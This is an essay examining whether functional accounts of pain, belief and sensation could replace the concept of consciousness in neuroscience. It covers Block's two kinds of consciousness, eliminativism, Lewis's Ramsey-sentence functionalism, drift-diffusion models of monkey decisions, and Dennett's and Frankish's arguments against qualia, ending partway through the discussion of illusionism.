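# Could functional accounts of thought, emotion and sensation replace talk of consciousness in neuroscience?

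## What would be replaced, and with what

Consciousness, in the sense that neuroscientists and philosophers argue over, is having experiences, such as seeing a colour or being in pain. Brain research has gone a long way towards explaining what sets off the states behind these experiences, how they change other brain states and what behaviour they lead to. Some researchers expect such functional explanations to cover the whole mind, so that the word "consciousness" will either turn out to name certain functions or drop out of the science. Others reply that even a complete account of what a state does omits what it is like to be in that state, and some add that the living material of the brain matters too.

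When someone takes hold of a pan handle that is hotter than expected, nerve endings in the skin that respond to damaging heat send signals to the spinal cord, and the hand jerks away. *Flexion Reflex Pathways* (Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick, 2001) traces the withdrawal to a circuit with several synaptic links, and according to the textbook chapter *Reflexes*, the arm has typically moved before the person registers any pain. The pain then comes in two waves, a prick followed by a burn. In *The Fine Tuning of Pain Thresholds* (2010), Plaghki, Decruynaere and colleagues heated volunteers' skin with a laser and calculated that signals for the prick travel at about 13 metres per second and those for the burn at about 0.8, so over a metre of nerve the burn lags the prick by more than a second. The slow fibres set off pain at skin temperatures 2.5 to 3°C lower than the fast ones do. The paper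 therefore describes pain as a double alarm, with a slow, sensitive part for gradual warming and a fast part for sudden, stronger heat.

The person also learns. *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain* treats the experience of pain as a teaching signal, the kind that keeps a child from touching a hot stove twice. The learning models behind that description need only a prediction error, the difference between the expected outcome and the actual one. Finally, the person says "that hurt", runs the hand under the tap and warns the next person in the kitchen.

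A functional account can include detection, withdrawal, learning and report. A functional state is defined by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states, regardless of what it is made of or how it feels. Functionalism is the view that mental states in general are functional states. In a deliberately simple example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on functionalism, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, wincing, the belief that something is wrong with the body and the desire to be rid of the state. The physical state that plays this role in a given creature, such as a pattern of activity in certain neurons, is pain's realiser in that creature.

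People who find such an account incomplete say it leaves out the most obvious fact about the burn, that it hurt. Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, trace this objection to a contrast between functional properties, which consist in how a state relates to other things, and painfulness, which seems to belong to the experience in itself.

In *Investigations into an overlooked early component of painful nociceptive withdrawal reflex responses*, Thorell, Ydrefors and colleagues (2023) examined recordings from 40 women, half of whom had the chronic pain condition fibromyalgia. Electrical pulses to the sole of the foot made a muscle in the shin contract 50 to 150 milliseconds later, and each woman rated what she had felt from 0 to 10, with 4 standing for "just noticeable pain". Of 445 reflexes, 63 came with a rating below 4. The protective movement can therefore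 occur when the person reports no pain, so pain and withdrawal are not the same thing. This is consistent with functionalism, because a functional account also includes the act of rating and the further states it depends on. The experiment distinguishes one function from another, but it doesn't show whether the hurt is anything beyond the functions taken together.

### Two meanings of "consciousness"

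Part of the trouble is the word "consciousness" itself. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block (1995) called consciousness a "mongrel concept" and compared it with the confusion of heat and temperature in early physics. Experimenters in seventeenth-century Florence used one term for both, and they got opposite answers about which of two sources was hotter when they tested whether each could melt paraffin and when they measured how much ice each melted in a given time.

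Block proposed replacing the single concept of consciousness with two. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, or how a state feels to the one who has it. Block admits that he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to examples such as seeing, smelling and having pains. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block gives speech the least weight of these because he wants to allow that chimpanzees, which cannot report anything in words, have access-conscious states. In the kitchen example, access consciousness lets the person use the fact of the burn in deciding to turn on the tap, while phenomenal consciousness is the pain the person feels. Philosophers also call the felt qualities of experience qualia, though some include more in the definition, for instance that qualia are private or beyond description.

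Block shows that the concepts of phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness differ by describing cases in which one might apply without the other. In one case, a person deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been pounding outside for some time. Block suggests that the person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. The opposite case is based on blindsight, a condition that follows damage to the primary visual cortex. Patients say they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet some guess well above chance whether, say, a line there is vertical or horizontal. Block imagines a patient who learns to prompt such guesses at will and so simply knows about the line, without any visual experience of it. This patient would have access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness. Block knows of no real patient like this, and the drill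 case can be interpreted in other ways, so the cases are better evidence that the concepts differ than that they refer to different things. Block thinks that phenomenal consciousness is not functional, but recommends access consciousness to those who disagree, as a good candidate for what phenomenal consciousness might reduce to.

Ignoring this distinction leads to a common mistake. Blindsight patients do not spontaneously act on what lies in the blind field, and several writers concluded from this that the function of consciousness must be to make information usable. But the patients appear to lack both kinds of consciousness for those stimuli. Access consciousness consists in information being usable, so it takes a further argument to show that felt experience produces that usability. People can make the same mistake about pain. Those born unable to feel it suffer constant burns, wounds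 and fractures, and die young without a protective environment, as Plaghki and colleagues point out. But their warning signals usually fail too, so their injuries show the value of the whole warning system and cannot show what the feeling of pain contributes to it.

### Reducing, denying and dropping the word

"Doing without consciousness" can mean different things. A reductionist agrees that consciousness exists but explains it as something more basic, just as physicists explained heat as molecular motion without denying that heat exists. Someone else may deny that phenomenal consciousness exists. A scientist with no opinion on either point may want colleagues to stop using the word because it hinders their work.

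*Eliminativism about consciousness* (Irvine and Sprevak, 2018) distinguishes entity eliminativism, which denies that consciousness exists, from discourse eliminativism, which advises scientists to stop talking about it. Entity eliminativists must agree with their opponents on what consciousness would be like if it existed, since otherwise they disagree only about words, and then show that nothing like that exists. Discourse eliminativists must show that the concept harms research, perhaps because it groups unlike things together or causes disputes that no evidence can settle. They must also offer a better way of working, because scientists seldom abandon a concept just because it has been criticized. Their advice applies only to serious science, so patients and novelists can still talk about consciousness.

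A person can hold either view without the other. The physicist Ernst Mach denied that atoms exist, writing that the atom "exists only in our understanding". But Mach wanted physicists to keep talking and thinking in terms of atoms, because this helped them make predictions and discoveries. Mach was thus an entity eliminativist who kept the discourse. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner took the reverse position on inner states, writing in 1953 that the objection to them is "not that they do not exist, but that they are not relevant" to the analysis of behaviour. *Eliminative Materialism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the more everyday example of weeds. Weeds exist, but botanists have no use for the category, because it groups plants by what gardeners dislike and cuts across natural kinds.

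Explaining pain as a process in nerve and brain would not by itself show whether pain is that process or never existed. Physicists still believed in light after explaining it as electromagnetic radiation, but physicians stopped believing in demons after explaining the behaviour once blamed on them as the effect of various disorders. Both explanations succeeded, and they differed in how much of the old idea survived. Radiation does most of what people had thought light does, while nothing in a theory of schizophrenia resembles a malevolent spirit. W. V. O. Quine doubted in 1960 that there was a real difference between explaining mental states as bodily states and repudiating them in favour of bodily states. William Lycan and George Pappas replied in 1972 that either the mental word refers to nothing, or it refers to a brain state and the view is ordinary reduction. Their reply seems right.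 Given a complete biology of the pain of a burn, a reductionist will say that the process is the hurting, an entity eliminativist that the process exists and the supposed inner quality does not, and an opponent of both that the process gives rise to the hurting. All three can accept the same measurements, so choosing between them also requires deciding what people meant by "the hurting" and whether anything in the biology is close enough to that to be called by the same name.

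### How the word left the laboratory and came back

Scientists have tried to do without the word "consciousness" before. In 1902 the anatomist Charles Minot urged readers of the journal *Science* to treat consciousness as a strictly biological problem, but in 1913 the psychologist John B. Watson wrote in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views It* that psychology must "discard all reference to consciousness". He predicted that within a few years it would be possible to write a psychology in terms of stimulus, response and habit without ever using the word. His followers, the behaviourists, distrusted evidence from introspection and largely kept subjective experience out of experimental psychology for much of the first half of the twentieth century.

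Neuroscientists often date the return of consciousness to their field to around 1990. In *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness* (1990), Francis Crick and Christof Koch remarked that most work in cognitive science and neuroscience "makes no reference to consciousness". They attributed this partly to the legacy of behaviourism and partly to the lack of any obvious way to approach the problem. They proposed starting with visual awareness and looking for the neural activity that goes with it, which they suspected was rhythmic firing at 40 to 70 cycles per second. They declined to define consciousness and set aside the problem of qualia for the time being. Block later objected that even if such rhythms explained how the brain joins the colour of an object to its shape, they would not explain what it is like to see red.

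The story that scientists stopped talking about consciousness and later resumed fits academic psychology better than medicine. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020) point out in *A little history goes a long way* that physicians never stopped. In the 1930s and 1940s, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield applied electric current to the brains of awake epileptic patients and recorded what they said they experienced. From the 1950s to the 1970s, psychologists studied people with amnesia, people with blindsight and people whose cerebral hemispheres surgeons had disconnected to control epilepsy. In all three groups, they found patients who responded appropriately to things they denied seeing, or denied having seen before. Researchers needed a term to describe this mismatch between correct responses and sincere denials, and "consciousness" was already available.

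The field that grew from this work is large and unsettled. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite one review that counted more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, and another that found that only 15 per cent of experiments on the theories challenged any of them. These figures could reflect a bad concept, as its critics can argue, or equally a habit of designing experiments to confirm a favoured theory, which a change of vocabulary would not fix.

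There are now four competing positions on what consciousness is. Functionalists hold that pain, fear and seeing are functional states, so a complete account of what these states do would also be an account of consciousness. Illusionists hold that experiences only seem to have phenomenal properties, and that the task is to explain why they seem to. Their opponents hold that experience really has a felt character and that no description of functions captures it, a difficulty philosophers call the hard problem. Others hold that consciousness depends both on living tissue and on the functions it performs. Discourse eliminativism is a proposal about how to do science, and a researcher could combine it with any of the four.

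## Thought defined by what it does

Functionalism is most persuasive as an account of thought. Believing that it is raining involves no obvious feeling comparable to the sting of a burn. The important facts about the belief seem to be its causes, what else the person concludes from it and what the person does as a result, and a functional account describes exactly these. If functionalism could not explain thought, it would be unlikely to explain pain or the experience of colour.

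### Between behaviour and brain tissue

Philosophers developed modern functionalism in the 1960s, largely in reply to two older theories of mind. Logical behaviourists held that a statement about someone's mind means the same as a statement about how that person is disposed to behave. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), "Henry has a toothache" would mean roughly that Henry is disposed to moan and rub his jaw. This kind of translation fails for someone like Gene, who believes it is going to rain but leaves his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. The belief leads people to carry umbrellas only if they also want to stay dry, so the behaviourist cannot define it without mentioning a desire, which is another mental state. Behaviourists in the laboratory had a similar problem. They trained rats with food while keeping them at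 a fraction of their normal weight, so the training relied on hunger, which their theory did not include.

Functionalists, like behaviourists, link mental states to behaviour, but they treat a mental state as a real inner cause whose effects depend on the person's other inner states. In *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, the philosopher David Lewis (1966) defined an experience by its typical causes and effects. This definition allows for two exceptions that behaviourists cannot describe correctly: a perfect actor who pretends for life to have an experience, and a total paralytic who has the experience but can never show it. The actor lacks the state that typically produces the behaviour, while the paralytic is in that state.

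The other rival was the identity theory, which J. J. C. Smart and others put forward in the 1950s. On this theory, each type of mental state is a type of brain state, just as water is H2O. In the stock example, pain is the firing of C-fibres, the slow nerve fibres whose signals cause the burning second wave of pain. Identity theorists can account for actors and paralysed people, because a brain state and the behaviour it usually causes can each occur without the other. Functionalists object that the theory ties each mental state to one kind of tissue.

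Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, argued that an identity theorist must find a single physical and chemical state shared by every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile, octopus or extraterrestrial, and impossible for any creature that cannot feel pain. Putnam conceded that separate evolution might produce such a state, as it gave octopuses and mammals eyes with almost the same structure from different kinds of cell. But identity theorists make their claim about every psychological state, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. If an octopus and a mammal can both be hungry, but the physical state behind their hunger differs, the theory "has collapsed". Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that such a case exists. An identity theorist could reply that hunger is the state of being in either the mammalian condition or the octopus one, but Putnam dismissed this as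 ad hoc.

Putnam also gave a reason to expect the functional theory to do better. People already judge whether an animal is thirsty by its behaviour, and would not call it thirsty unless it tried to drink and stopped once it had drunk enough. Similar behaviour is some evidence of similar functional organisation, and much weaker evidence of similar chemistry. Thirsty animals are therefore more likely to share a functional state than a physical one.

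Multiple realisability is the idea that different physical states can play the same mental role. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, illustrates it with memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees. Most philosophers of science and mind still accept the argument, but critics now dispute many of its examples. One is a famous experiment in which researchers redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the ferrets could still see. But they saw much worse than normal ferrets, and their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. Function and tissue had changed together, roughly as an identity theorist would predict.

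*On Multiple Realization* (2017), a post by defenders of a limited identity theory on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that evidence of different brains evolving the same psychological function often falls well short of proof, though it allows that some good cases may exist. Weiskopf disagrees in *The functional unity of special science kinds* (2020), comparing the early stages of vision across species to argue that different mechanisms do converge on common functions. Whether two brains share a function depends largely on how finely one describes it. Human and bee memory are alike if memory means storing information for later use, but may differ if the description includes how fast memories form and fade.

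Putnam's argument is therefore weaker than its reputation suggests, at least for the animals that biologists can study. But functionalism does not depend on it. If every hungry animal on Earth turned out to use the same circuit, biologists would have learned what plays the role of hunger here, but that circuit could still count as hunger because of the role it plays. Lewis accepted both functional definitions and the identity theory, and used the definitions to argue that mental states are identical to physical states.

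### Lewis's method of definition

Lewis compared the mind to a combination lock on a bicycle chain. Being unlocked is the state that setting the right combination typically causes, and that typically lets the lock open when someone pulls it gently. A person can know this without knowing what is inside the lock. Someone who takes it apart will find a row of slotted discs. Setting the combination lines up the slots, which lets the lock open, so in this lock being unlocked is having the slots lined up.

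Putnam had modelled the mind on a machine table, a list giving the probability of each next state and each output for every combination of present state and input. A state in such a table is the state of the whole system at a moment, whereas a person has many beliefs and desires at once. Most functionalists now prefer a method that Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, adapted from the logician Frank Ramsey. It begins with a theory that contains mental words, and a theory of three sentences is enough to show how it works:

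- Light from falling rain reaching the eyes tends to cause the belief that it is raining.
- A recent soaking tends to cause the desire to stay dry.
- The belief that it is raining and the desire to stay dry together tend to cause the person to pick up an umbrella.

The next step is to join the sentences and replace each mental term with a variable. This gives the theory's Ramsey sentence, which contains no mental words: there are states *x* and *y* such that light from falling rain tends to cause *x*, a recent soaking tends to cause *y*, and *x* and *y* together tend to cause the person to pick up an umbrella. The belief that it is raining is then defined as whatever state fills the place of *x*, and the desire to stay dry as whatever state fills the place of *y*, in the one pair of states that makes the whole sentence true. Each definition mentions the other state, but the definitions are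 not circular, because both come at once from a sentence about rain, soakings and umbrellas. Gene is no longer a problem either, since he has *x* without *y*.

Suppose neuroscientists discover that a pattern of neural activity, N1, fills the place of *x*. The belief is by definition the state in that place, so the belief is N1. Lewis stressed that this is a deduction, whereas many identity theorists had thought that scientists first find a correlation between a mental state and a brain state and then choose to treat the two as one for simplicity. Lewis compared the discovery to the end of a detective story. The detective explains that X, Y and Z conspired to commit a murder, and describes what each did. If the listeners learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did those things, and that nobody else did, they must conclude that X is Plum, not merely that X is correlated with Plum.

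The three sentences are far too few for a real definition, since an umbrella dispenser with a light sensor and a damp sensor could almost satisfy them. Lewis's full theory would contain all the platitudes about the mind that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows, such as "toothache is a kind of pain". Only most of them would have to be true, so common sense could be wrong about a few. But if nothing in the head came close to fitting them, mental words would refer to nothing, much like "the moon of Venus".

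Functionalists disagree about which theory to start from. Analytic functionalists such as Lewis use common knowledge, because they want to capture what words like "belief" mean. Psychofunctionalists, following Jerry Fodor, use the best scientific psychology, so they can include states that only experiments reveal, such as the decay of a memory trace, and leave out any that lack scientific evidence. A definition from common sense may be so loose that the economy of Bolivia satisfies it, while one from human psychology may exclude a creature whose mind works a little differently. Block therefore argues in *Troubles with Functionalism* that functionalism has the same faults that functionalists find in behaviourism and the identity theory. He supports this argument by imagining a nation of people acting as neurons.

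Functionalists also disagree about whether a mental state is the realiser of a role or the condition of having one. Lewis identified the state with the realiser, so hunger in an octopus and hunger in a human could be different states that do the same job. Role functionalists identify hunger with having some state that does that job, so the octopus and the human can be in the same mental state. They then have to explain how hunger causes anything. If a neural pattern is enough by itself to make someone reach for bread, the more abstract property of having some such pattern seems to have no further effect. The dispute makes little difference in the laboratory, because researchers on either side would look for both the role and whatever fills it.

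### Deciding which way the dots move

Neuroscientists have worked out one small piece of thinking in this way. A monkey watches moving dots on a screen. Some drift together to the left or right while the rest jump about at random, and the monkey reports their direction by looking at one of two targets. The experimenter makes the task harder by reducing the share of dots that drift together.

From the late 1980s, William Newsome and colleagues used the task to study the middle temporal area (MT), a part of the visual cortex where each neuron responds most strongly to motion in a particular direction. In 1990 they showed that a weak electric current in a cluster of these neurons biased the monkey's choices towards the direction that the cluster favoured. In 2002 Jamie Roitman and Michael Shadlen let monkeys answer as soon as they were ready, and recorded from the lateral intraparietal area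 (LIP), a region further along the path from vision to eye movement. A neuron's firing climbed gradually before the monkey chose the target that the neuron responded to. It climbed faster when the motion was stronger, but just before the eyes moved it reached about the same level at every motion strength.

This is what one would expect if the brain adds up evidence until it has enough. The drift-diffusion model states the idea precisely. A running total starts at zero. Evidence for the correct answer pushes it upwards at an average rate called the drift, *v*, while noise of size *s* jostles it up and down. The decision comes when the total reaches a bound, at +*a* for the correct answer or −*a* for the wrong one. Two formulas follow:

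- probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*av*/*s*²))
- mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*/*s*²)

When drift, bound and noise all equal 1, the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 88 per cent. The mean decision time is tanh(1), about 0.76 units. There is a simple way to check the second figure. Noise pushes the total up as much as down, so on average the total at the moment of decision equals the drift multiplied by the time taken. With 88 per cent of decisions ending at +1 and 12 per cent at −1, the average final total is 0.76, and at a drift of 1 it takes 0.76 units of time to get there. (The signals also need time to reach the brain, and the eyes need time to move, which researchers add separately.)

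If weaker motion halves the drift, accuracy falls to about 73 per cent and the mean decision time rises to 0.92 units. If the monkey is more cautious, which raises the bound to 2, accuracy rises to 98 per cent but the mean time increases to 1.93 units. A single mechanism thus explains why hard choices are slower and less accurate, and why taking longer improves accuracy.

The running total is a functional state. Signals about motion change it, its present value depends on its earlier value, and it triggers an eye movement when it reaches the bound. The equations don't specify what it is made of. Neurons in LIP seemed to realise it, but in 2016 Leor Katz and colleagues temporarily silenced that area and found that the monkeys chose about as well as before, whereas silencing MT badly impaired them. Researchers had to look more widely for what realises the total, but they could keep the account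 of how evidence leads to choice. Functionalists would expect this, because they treat finding a role and finding what realises it as separate discoveries.

The model predicts the monkeys' choices and their timing without assuming any conscious experience, though the monkeys may well have seen the dots consciously. It is less clear whether this kind of explanation extends to thought in general. The monkeys were trained at length to choose between two answers, and a belief about the capital of France is not a running total of anything. The experiments show that a functional explanation of one kind of deciding can be exact and testable, but not that belief and desire can be explained in the same way, which some philosophers think is impossible.

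### The case against belief and desire

Lewis accepted that, on his method, beliefs and desires do not exist if the common-sense theory of the mind is badly wrong. Philosophers call this theory folk psychology, and its central principle is that people tend to do what they believe will best get them what they want. Paul and Patricia Churchland argued in the 1980s that the theory probably is badly wrong. They expect neuroscience to replace beliefs and desires, as medicine replaced demons, rather than reduce them to brain states.

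The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several reasons eliminative materialists gave for rejecting folk psychology, the everyday theory of beliefs and desires. They argued that it has stagnated and doesn't explain why people dream, how they learn or what goes wrong in mental illness. They also pointed out that folk theories of physics, biology and disease all proved radically mistaken, and that the mind is a harder subject than any of those. Finally, beliefs seem to be structured like sentences, since believing that the president dislikes terrorists differs from believing that terrorists dislike the president. But Patricia Churchland could see nothing in the firing of neurons that resembles a sentence.

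These objections are not decisive, because a theory can be incomplete without being false, and folk psychology was never meant to explain dreams. Zenon Pylyshyn replied to the point about sentences that nobody would look for a program's symbols in the shapes of a computer's circuits, so the wiring of the brain may be the wrong place to look for beliefs. Folk psychology also predicts behavior. Two people who agree to meet under the station clock next Thursday usually both turn up, and no measurement of their neurons could at present have predicted it. The Churchlands answer that false theories often look successful until a better one arrives, as the theory of phlogiston, the substance that burning was supposed to release, once did to chemists. Success therefore does not guarantee truth, but that is no reason to think folk psychology false until the better theory exists.

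Rosenberg (2022), in *How to be an Eliminativist*, claims that neuroscience can now explain how rats navigate without attributing beliefs to them. Grid cells and other neurons in the entorhinal cortex carry information about the layout of the rat's surroundings and about its speed and direction. Place cells in the hippocampus combine these signals, and a neuroscientist can tell where the rat is from which place cells are firing. Activity returning to the hippocampus from the prefrontal cortex reveals which of two paths the rat will take. Rosenberg argues that the order and strength of neural firing fully explain the rat's navigation, and that nothing in this process is *about* the maze in the way that a belief is about something. Human brains have the same types of neuron in a similar arrangement, so Rosenberg concludes that humans have no beliefs either.

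Rosenberg sums up the findings by saying that neural processes "do exactly what beliefs do for the subject, without being anything like beliefs". A functionalist can accept the first half of this and reject the second, because by Lewis's definition a state that does exactly what a belief does is a belief. Rosenberg answers that common sense distinguishes beliefs by their content (what they are about) and holds that they cause actions because of that content. On the analysis that Rosenberg takes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, neuroscientists who speak of "representation" mean only that some inner state correlates with the surroundings or matches their structure, in a way that explains how the animal succeeds at its task. Rosenberg thinks this is not enough to make the state a belief.

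The main question is how much of the common-sense idea of belief must be true for beliefs to exist. Stephen Stich, who once argued that beliefs don't exist, later pointed out that philosophers have no agreed rule for how wrong a theory must be before we conclude that the things it describes don't exist. Without such a rule, the neuroscience of rats cannot show that beliefs are unreal. It can show that any beliefs rats have are unlike sentences, but many defenders of belief already accept that.

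### Can anyone believe that there are no beliefs?

Critics of the Churchlands often argue that eliminativism refutes itself. They say that sincerely asserting something requires believing it, so anyone who sincerely asserts that there are no beliefs has at least one. Eliminativists reply that this argument assumes the folk psychology they reject, because it takes for granted that assertion requires belief. They expect a future science to explain assertion without beliefs.

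Paul Boghossian's 1990 version of the objection is harder to answer. A belief or a sentence has content if there are conditions under which it would be true. Boghossian argued that the best reasons for denying content to mental states apply equally to sentences. The eliminativist's own sentence, "there are no beliefs", would then have no truth conditions, and it would be unclear what the eliminativist is claiming.

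Rosenberg accepts that language has no content of this kind and tries to explain how language works without such content. Mathematical models by Brian Skyrms show that signalling can evolve among organisms as simple as microbes, which coordinate their behaviour without thought. Human speech might be a far more elaborate system of the same sort. On truth, Rosenberg points to the liar paradox, in which a Cretan says that all Cretans are liars, and which has long gone unsolved. If nobody knows whether the word "true" names a property, or which one, an objection that depends on truth should not carry much weight.

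But Rosenberg also needs to say that neuroscience is better than folk psychology, and he cannot say that it is better because it is true. He therefore supposes that successful theories share some unknown property, which he calls being "eurt", while weak ones are "eslaf", and leaves later research to find out what these properties are. He adds that eliminativists would be glad if they turned out to be truth and falsity after all. This avoids a contradiction but leaves much unexplained. If being eurt means describing the world correctly, then theories have content, and Boghossian's objection returns. If it means something else, eliminativists have yet to describe it. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey had similarly concluded that Boghossian's objection makes eliminativism implausible but not incoherent.

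### Do the old categories fit the brain?

Research on whether psychological categories match brain systems gives some indication of whether the Churchlands' prediction will prove right. An early case was the patient H.M., who lost the ability to form many kinds of new memory after surgeons removed much of his hippocampus. He could still improve at drawing while watching his hand in a mirror, although he did not remember having practised. Researchers kept the word "memory" but concluded that it covers at least two abilities that depend on different parts of the brain.

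In 2021 Elizabeth Beam and colleagues looked at many categories at once, using a computer to analyse the text and data of nearly 20,000 brain-imaging articles and group mental functions by the brain structures reported with them. In articles set aside for testing, these groups predicted the links between structure and function better than the standard expert frameworks in neuroscience and psychiatry did. The inherited categories are therefore not the best available, but the computer built the new groups from psychological terms that researchers already used, so the study revises the old vocabulary rather than replacing it.

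Some philosophers would go further in particular cases. Edouard Machery, for example, is a discourse eliminativist about "concepts". He argues that psychologists should stop using the term because it covers several different kinds of stored information. Studies of this kind deal mostly with abilities such as memory and attention and seldom with belief or desire, so they test the Churchlands' main claim only indirectly. So far, their results support the middle position, revisionary materialism, on which science will keep parts of folk psychology, correct others and drop the rest.

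### Whether thinking has a feel of its own

Another objection is that beliefs exist, but there is more to them than their functions. Terence Horgan, John Tienson, Galen Strawson and others hold that conscious thinking has a felt character of its own, called cognitive phenomenology, beyond any images or inner speech that accompany it. If it exists, a functional account of thought faces the same objection as a functional account of pain, and thought is no longer easier to explain by its function.

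Horgan and Tienson ask their readers to listen to the words "dogs dogs dog dog dogs". Most people hear only noise. They then learn that "dog" can be a verb meaning to follow, and that the words form a sentence meaning that dogs followed by other dogs follow dogs. On a second hearing, the sounds are the same but the experience is different. Horgan and Tienson conclude that the difference lies in the conscious grasp of a meaning.

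Rosenberg does not deny that people have conscious experiences, but he explains the example differently. In his view, the second hearing sets off new mental images, perhaps of dogs chasing one another, and these account for the whole change. He suggests trying "visiting relatives can be boring" in both its senses and asking whether anything changes besides the imagery. He adds that people may attribute different meanings to the same silent sounds because of what the thinker does next. Meaning would then depend partly on behaviour, not only on how the thought feels.

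The example isn't enough to establish which explanation is right, because learning the grammar changes several things at once. The listener groups the words differently, may imagine a different rhythm and stress, and may feel a little satisfaction at solving a puzzle. Someone trying to isolate a feeling of pure thought would have to change only the meaning, keep everything else the same, and then trust the listener's report of what remained. Philosophers who have tried this on themselves disagree about the result.

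The two hearings also differ functionally. After the second, the listener can paraphrase the sentence, say which dogs are following others and notice if someone changes the word order. A functional account can explain these abilities whether or not a special feeling comes with them. If Horgan and Tienson are right, the account still leaves out part of what conscious thinking is like. On Rosenberg's view, anything it leaves out belongs to the images, sounds and bodily feelings that accompany thought, so the argument over felt qualities is about sensation.

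## The view that experience has no special inner qualities

If sensations have no felt qualities beyond what they do, a functional account of them leaves nothing out. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1988) gave the best-known argument that they have no such qualities in *Quining Qualia*. Dennett accepted that people have conscious experiences, and that something going on in a person makes an experience one of coffee and not of tea. He denied that any property of experience is special in the way philosophers took qualia to be.

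### Changing tastes

Dennett attacked the traditional idea that a quale, such as the taste of coffee, has four features. It is supposed to be ineffable, because no description conveys exactly how the coffee tastes. It is supposed to be intrinsic, meaning that it belongs to the experience in itself and does not depend on how the drinker reacts. It is also supposed to be private, so nobody can compare it with anyone else's, and directly apprehensible, so the drinker knows it just by having it.

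In Dennett's main example, two professional coffee tasters no longer enjoy the coffee they once liked. One says it tastes the same as ever but he has stopped liking the taste. The other says he would still like the old taste, but the coffee no longer tastes that way to him. If they had direct access to their qualia, each should be able to tell which of these had happened to him. Dennett thinks neither can. Each man is comparing today's coffee with a memory, and a change in his standards could leave him with the same impression as a change in the taste.

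The example also casts doubt on the idea that tastes are intrinsic. In Irvine and Sprevak's version, a novice who finds wine nasty and cannot tell one bottle from another later becomes an enthusiast. It is hard to believe that the taste itself stayed the same while the drinker's enjoyment and ability to tell wines apart changed so much, so how wine tastes seems to depend partly on how the drinker responds to it.

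Dennett accepted that experiences are private and ineffable in a weaker, practical sense. People's visual systems sort colours slightly differently, so two people may disagree about whether a paint chip is blue and struggle to explain why. But they can find such differences by testing, and each one they find makes their experiences a little less private. Dennett found nothing that had the four features in their strong form, and concluded that "there simply are no qualia at all". He compared the word "qualia" to *élan vital*, the life force that biologists no longer believe in. Someone could keep that name for DNA, but it would only cause confusion.

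The usual reply is that Dennett's definition of qualia is too strict. Michael Tye agrees that intrinsic, non-representational qualia are a myth, but finds it very difficult to deny that experiences have introspectible properties that make up what it is like to have them. Philosophers have nicknamed these properties "diet qualia". On this view, the experience of a burn has diet qualia if it hurts, even if people can describe the pain, compare it with other people's and be mistaken about it.

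Dennett had expected this reply. Sydney Shoemaker defined qualia as the "phenomenal" features by which experiences resemble and differ from one another, and Dennett asked which features those were. Some of his visual states made him think about going to bed, and he could notice this feature of them by introspection, but it hardly seems to be a quale. Dennett suspected that any attempt to exclude such cases would bring back the four traditional features. This is a fair challenge to anyone trying to define qualia, but it does not refute someone who only points to an example, such as the hurt of a burn.

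### Lara's blue things turn yellow

Irvine and Sprevak therefore rebuilt the argument to work against diet qualia too. A surgeon operates on Lara's brain while she is asleep. When she wakes, things that used to look blue to her look yellow, and nobody else notices a change. Lara would naturally say that her colour experience has changed. But it could also be that her experience of these things is the same as yesterday and the surgeon has changed her memories of how they used to look.

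Introspection cannot help Lara decide, because the world would look different from how she remembers it in either case. Suppose neuroscience is complete and she has full scans of her brain from before and after the operation. The scans show that the surgeon altered her memory system and left her sensory pathways alone. Lara can conclude from this that her experience is unchanged only if the experience arises before her brain draws on memory. If it arises afterwards, the change to her memory system could have changed the experience as well. Scans showing altered sensory pathways would raise the same difficulty, because the alteration could have affected her experience, what she retrieves from memory, or both.

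To interpret the scans, then, Lara needs to know where in the sequence of neural events her experience occurs. She could try to match the events with her introspective reports, but the reliability of those reports is itself in doubt. Irvine and Sprevak conclude that she has no idea which colour quale she is having. They argue that if neither introspection nor science can detect which quale a person has, qualia make no detectable difference to anything, and there is no good reason to believe in them. They quote Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that a thing in a box that only its owner can see "cancels out, whatever it is".

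They concede two weaknesses in the argument. First, Lara's uncertainty is about a comparison between two days, but people also make comparisons within a single moment. Someone looking at green grass, grey rock and blue sky can tell at once that these look different, apparently without relying on memory. Second, people who accept the argument still seem to themselves to have qualia. That appearance is apparently their evidence for believing in qualia, so an eliminativist has to explain both the appearance and the belief.

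The first weakness is serious, because the argument needs Lara to be wholly ignorant of her qualia. A reductionist also has a reply that Irvine and Sprevak do not discuss. If an object's looking yellow to someone is identical to a certain stage of visual processing, researchers can try to identify that stage by working out which one best explains how people discriminate, remember and report colours. Lara could then interpret her scans. The argument is more damaging to the view that qualia are something beyond all such processes, since no theory of the processes would show how qualia relate to them.

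### What illusionists deny

*Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (Frankish, 2016) starts with a fact that Irvine and Sprevak leave unexplained, which is that experience seems to have special inner qualities. Frankish compares this to a person who appears to move objects by thought alone. An observer could revise physics to allow for psychic forces, explain the power by known forces such as electromagnetism, or look for the trick. Frankish recommends the third approach for consciousness. According to illusionists, introspection gives people a partial and distorted view of their own brain states, which makes complex physical properties seem to be simple felt qualities. Frankish calls these physical properties "quasi-phenomenal".

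Nicholas Humphrey compares the illusion of special inner qualities to the Penrose triangle, a drawing of a solid object that could not exist. The psychologist Richard Gregory designed an ungainly object that looks like a solid Penrose triangle from only one angle. Similarly, a brain state might look unremarkable to a neuroscientist and extraordinary to the person in it.

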